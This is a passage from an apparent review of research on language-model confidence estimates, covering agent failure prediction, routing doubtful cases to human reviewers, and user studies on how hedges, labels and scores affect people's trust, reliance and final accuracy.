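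Falling confidence during a task was no better as a warning of failure. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way into the task to 17% at three quarters, and it dropped slightly more on tasks that succeeded. An operator who stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have cancelled tasks that were going to succeed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) saw the opposite trend when they asked the working model itself for its confidence after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested grew more overconfident as they went. In another experiment, models could accept or decline programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a job was worth taking if the chance of success was above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with the chances they stated, but those chances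 were too high. GPT-4.1 made almost no profit even after seeing its earlier failures, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs and earned more.

A simpler signal can predict failure better than stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same simulated household task. For an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, stated confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.750 for the number of steps taken so far.

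*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that newer agents were clearly better calibrated. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. Calibration also improved when the researchers removed customer-service tasks with known errors, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from faulty answer keys.

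### Sending doubtful cases to people

If people had checked only the code in which an agent had less than 70% confidence, they would have missed 72% of the failed attempts in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments. Those attempts received at least 70% confidence in the ordinary review after the work. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs cut this share to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

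Schools and examiners have more experience of referring uncertain cases to people. Burleigh describes an automatic marking system, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, that sends essays to human raters when it has low confidence in its score. Burleigh also cites work on short answers in which sending low-confidence marks to people could remove all serious errors on about half of the test data. These systems used internal signals, not a language model's stated confidence.

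In Burleigh's data, all three small models stated lower confidence when the experts disagreed with each other. A single reviewer is therefore likely to be less reliable than usual on the cases sent for review, so the review-cost rule should use the reviewer's accuracy on those cases rather than on all cases.

None of these results comes from medicine or law, where a missed error can do much more harm and a specialist's time costs more. There is also little evidence from daily use. Burleigh simulated routing with stored judgements, and the other experiments used benchmarks with known answers. In a working service, nobody may learn whether the unreviewed answers were right. The published savings do not account for the cost of labelling questions to set the threshold.

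## Experiments and surveys with people

Xiong and colleagues list human-machine collaboration first among the uses for confidence estimates. An estimate that helps software choose between answers may still not help a person, who can misread it, ignore it or trust it too much.

Studies of users measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people believe an answer or the system that gave it. Good reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) measures it as the share of cases in which people do so. Final accuracy is how often people's final decisions are right.

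Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. A reader accepts 63 of the right answers and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so 81 of the 100 choices are good reliance. If the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the reader's final accuracy is also 81%. If each question has four options, the reader has to choose another option for the 25 questions where they rejected the chatbot's answer. If they get seven of those right, their final accuracy is 70%, the same as if they had accepted every answer.

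### What readers can tell from an explanation

People are poor at judging from a chatbot's explanation whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read language models' answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, without confidence scores, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they took from token probabilities for the exam questions and from P(True) for the trivia. The table shows how well people's estimates and the models' internal confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones when the models gave their usual explanations.

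| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information that was missing from their explanations. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which may have made that information look more useful than it would on an ordinary test.

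A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People gave the highest estimates when an explanation began "I am sure", lower ones for "I am somewhat sure" and the lowest for "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

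Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. After collecting the data, they kept only the ratings where it did, such as those of unsure-sounding explanations when confidence was low. People's estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently informative, so nobody had the chance to learn that the wording deserved attention.

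Matched wording improved participants' judgements, but it did not make the answers they chose themselves on the exam questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, and the experiment did not let them pass the question to someone who had that knowledge.

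### Labels and first impressions

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence displays through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. They first interviewed eight regular chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence".

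Interview participants did not agree on what a chatbot's confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so the user did not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even if the number is perfectly calibrated, a reader who takes 85% to mean "already checked" will check less than one who takes it to mean a 15% chance of error.

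In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer, such as a starting dose of 500 mg of the drug instead of 100 mg. Some people saw no indicator, and others saw a confidence label, a more prominent label in its own speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that sounded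 sure or unsure. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low confidence.

People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers respectively. A high-confidence indicator therefore raised perceived accuracy about as much as being right did, and the researchers found no sign that its effect depended on whether the answer was right.

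Plain labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, but many of the differences between formats, and between having an indicator and having none, were too small to distinguish from chance. More trust would not have been an improvement anyway, because the indicators in this experiment were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or on people's overall impression of the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. The level of confidence still affected how much trust changed. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence, and the drop was particularly large when a confident answer was wrong. Some of the difference may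 arise because people who saw high confidence had more trust to lose.

This experiment measured only trust. Participants saw a single example and made no decisions, so it cannot show whether confidence indicators improve reliance or final accuracy. Confidence also had weaker effects on trust for the medical question, though people in the survey most wanted to know how uncertain a chatbot was on questions of this kind.

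### Words, numbers and final answers

Small differences in wording can have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase | Share of the time people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
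| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages all rise in steps of four percentage points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of the middle phrases is uncertain. The gap between phrases expressing doubt and those expressing certainty is far too large to be chance. A developer who uses "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" interchangeably could still change how people behave.

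In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressions of uncertainty improve people's final decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some of these people, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The table shows the estimated averages.

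| Group | People | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine percentage points compared with the AI that did not hedge. Impersonal hedges raised it by four points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the word "I" caused the improvement.

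The hedges were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones, so people could not have used them to tell which answers to reject. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%), and both were well above the 64% accuracy of people who saw no hedges. This suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general. People also reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

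Greater caution helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right 74% of the time. With an AI that was right on 95% of questions, the same caution could waste time and lead people to reject right answers. The version with first-person hedges was the most helpful, but it would have looked like the worst if judged by trust alone. People's average willingness to use it in future was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges.

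Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar design to test numbers. They showed 192 people, in groups of 48, eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw the model's stated score for the whole answer, shown as an uncertainty bar. Another saw a diagram of the argument with a stated score for each claim. A third saw each word shaded according to its token probability.

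| What people saw | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One stated score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A stated score for each claim | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Token probability for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays raised accuracy, and the differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. With a single stated score, people accepted 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% without it. Both changes are for the worse, but they could also be due to chance. The score did lower people's confidence in their own final answers.

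People who saw the diagram of scores for separate claims opened the sources on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw only the answer, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere, but it did not make them more accurate. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more, which does not help when half its answers are wrong.

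First-person hedges added nine points in one experiment and a stated score took away four in the other, but this does not show that confidence is more useful in words than in numbers. The hedges were random, while the scores came from a model that may have been overconfident, and the experiments used different participants and interfaces. A fair comparison would express the same confidence in words to one group and as a number to another, then measure final accuracy. Warren and colleagues compared the formats side by side but did not ask people to make a decision.

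People also set their own thresholds for confidence scores, so the same percentage can lead one person to check an answer and another to accept it. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* includes a preliminary study of 181 people who answered questions with a model's help. One participant became very sceptical when the confidence was below 50%, while another grew comfortable with anything above 40%. A third relied on the AI regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer.

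### Do good calibration scores make confidence useful?

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Calibration to Collaboration* that researchers have assumed, without testing it, that uncertainty estimates help users. They reviewed 40 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty whose stated purpose was to help users. Most of the evaluations relied on measures such as ECE and the Brier score. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two papers used, 15 were multiple-choice, a format people rarely use when asking a chatbot questions. Only two had realistic questions that came from a real use and that people would also find hard, and none involved decisions with serious consequences.

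Devic and colleagues' main objection would apply even with better benchmarks. A joint decision depends partly on what the person already knows and how they respond to the number, and calibration measures neither. They cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with uncalibrated than with calibrated advice.

Exaggerated confidence can help if people give advice too little weight. Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model states an accurate 80%, and the reader averages the two to get 60%. If the reader accepts only answers they rate at 70% or above, they reject this one, although it is probably right. If the model had exaggerated its confidence to 100%, the reader's average would have been 70% and they would have accepted the answer. The exaggeration helps only because it cancels out the reader's mistake, and it would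 mislead anyone who took the number at face value.

Devic and colleagues want experiments that compare three groups: people who have a model's advice and its uncertainty, people who have only the advice, and people who have neither. Kim and colleagues had all three groups, but their hedges were random. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's real scores but had no group without AI.

Devic and colleagues argue against leaving user studies until later, even though benchmarks are cheap and quick, because a field can spend years improving the wrong measure. They point to research on explanations of AI decisions, which was mainly technical at first. Researchers later found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse.

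A stronger reply is that benchmarks can rule out signals that do not separate right answers from wrong ones, since no display could make those signals useful. Devic and colleagues also accept that the usual measures may be useful for selective prediction, where no person has to interpret the model's confidence.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, provide evidence that people can use an AI's confidence even when it is badly calibrated. They asked 200 people to judge whether a simulated AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a short animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. After each of 50 judgements, people learned whether they had been correct.

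The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence differed between groups. In the standard version, its typical confidence was about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. In the overconfident version, these figures were 88% and 50%. In the reversed version, the AI was more confident when it was wrong.

| The AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 judgements | Last 10 judgements |
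|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 judgements, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

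Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the confidence c that the AI states into the chance v that a person believes:

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 believes exactly the confidence the AI states. The researchers estimate that b and w initially averaged 0.60 and 0.69. With those values, a person treats a stated 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%, so they trust the AI too much mainly when it expresses doubt. After each judgement, b and w shift according to how far the person's belief was from the result. People can correct for overconfidence by lowering b, but correcting for reversed confidence requires a negative w, which means abandoning the idea that higher confidence makes an answer more likely to be right.

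The experiment supports part of the reply to Devic and colleagues. It suggests that people can use what discrimination benchmarks measure, and that a poor ECE need not matter to someone who has learned to adjust for it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, far better than language models usually achieve. People also got immediate feedback every time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose or a court case may never find out whether the answer was right, and without that feedback they can't learn to adjust.

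### When showing confidence makes a team worse

An overconfident model can discourage people from checking its answers. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and a reader who sees no confidence scores checks 40 at random. On average, the reader finds 12 errors and misses 18. If the model states at least 90% confidence in every answer, the reader may decide that ten checks are enough, and on average find three errors and miss 27. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with the overconfident AI initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% for the standard version. Feedback reduced the 62% to 19%, but the mistakes people made while learning would matter if the questions were medical.

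Confidence can also do harm when people already know which cases a model gets wrong. An accountant might ask a chatbot 80 questions about the text of some reports and 20 about their tables. The chatbot gets 72 of the text questions right but only eight of the table questions. The accountant knows it misreads tables, so they answer those 20 questions themselves and get them all right, giving 92 correct answers in total.

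Now suppose the chatbot states 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but only 40% of its answers about tables are right. If the accountant accepts ten of the 20 table answers because of the stated confidence, about four of those will be right, and the total falls to 86. The accountant had better information than the model's confidence provided, but partly disregarded it.

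Devic and colleagues cite theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that confidence has to complement a person's own judgement to improve the joint result. The experiments on exam and medical questions could not test this well, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. The accountant has no other way of spotting the eight wrong answers about text, so confidence would be useful to them if it were low on some of those answers.
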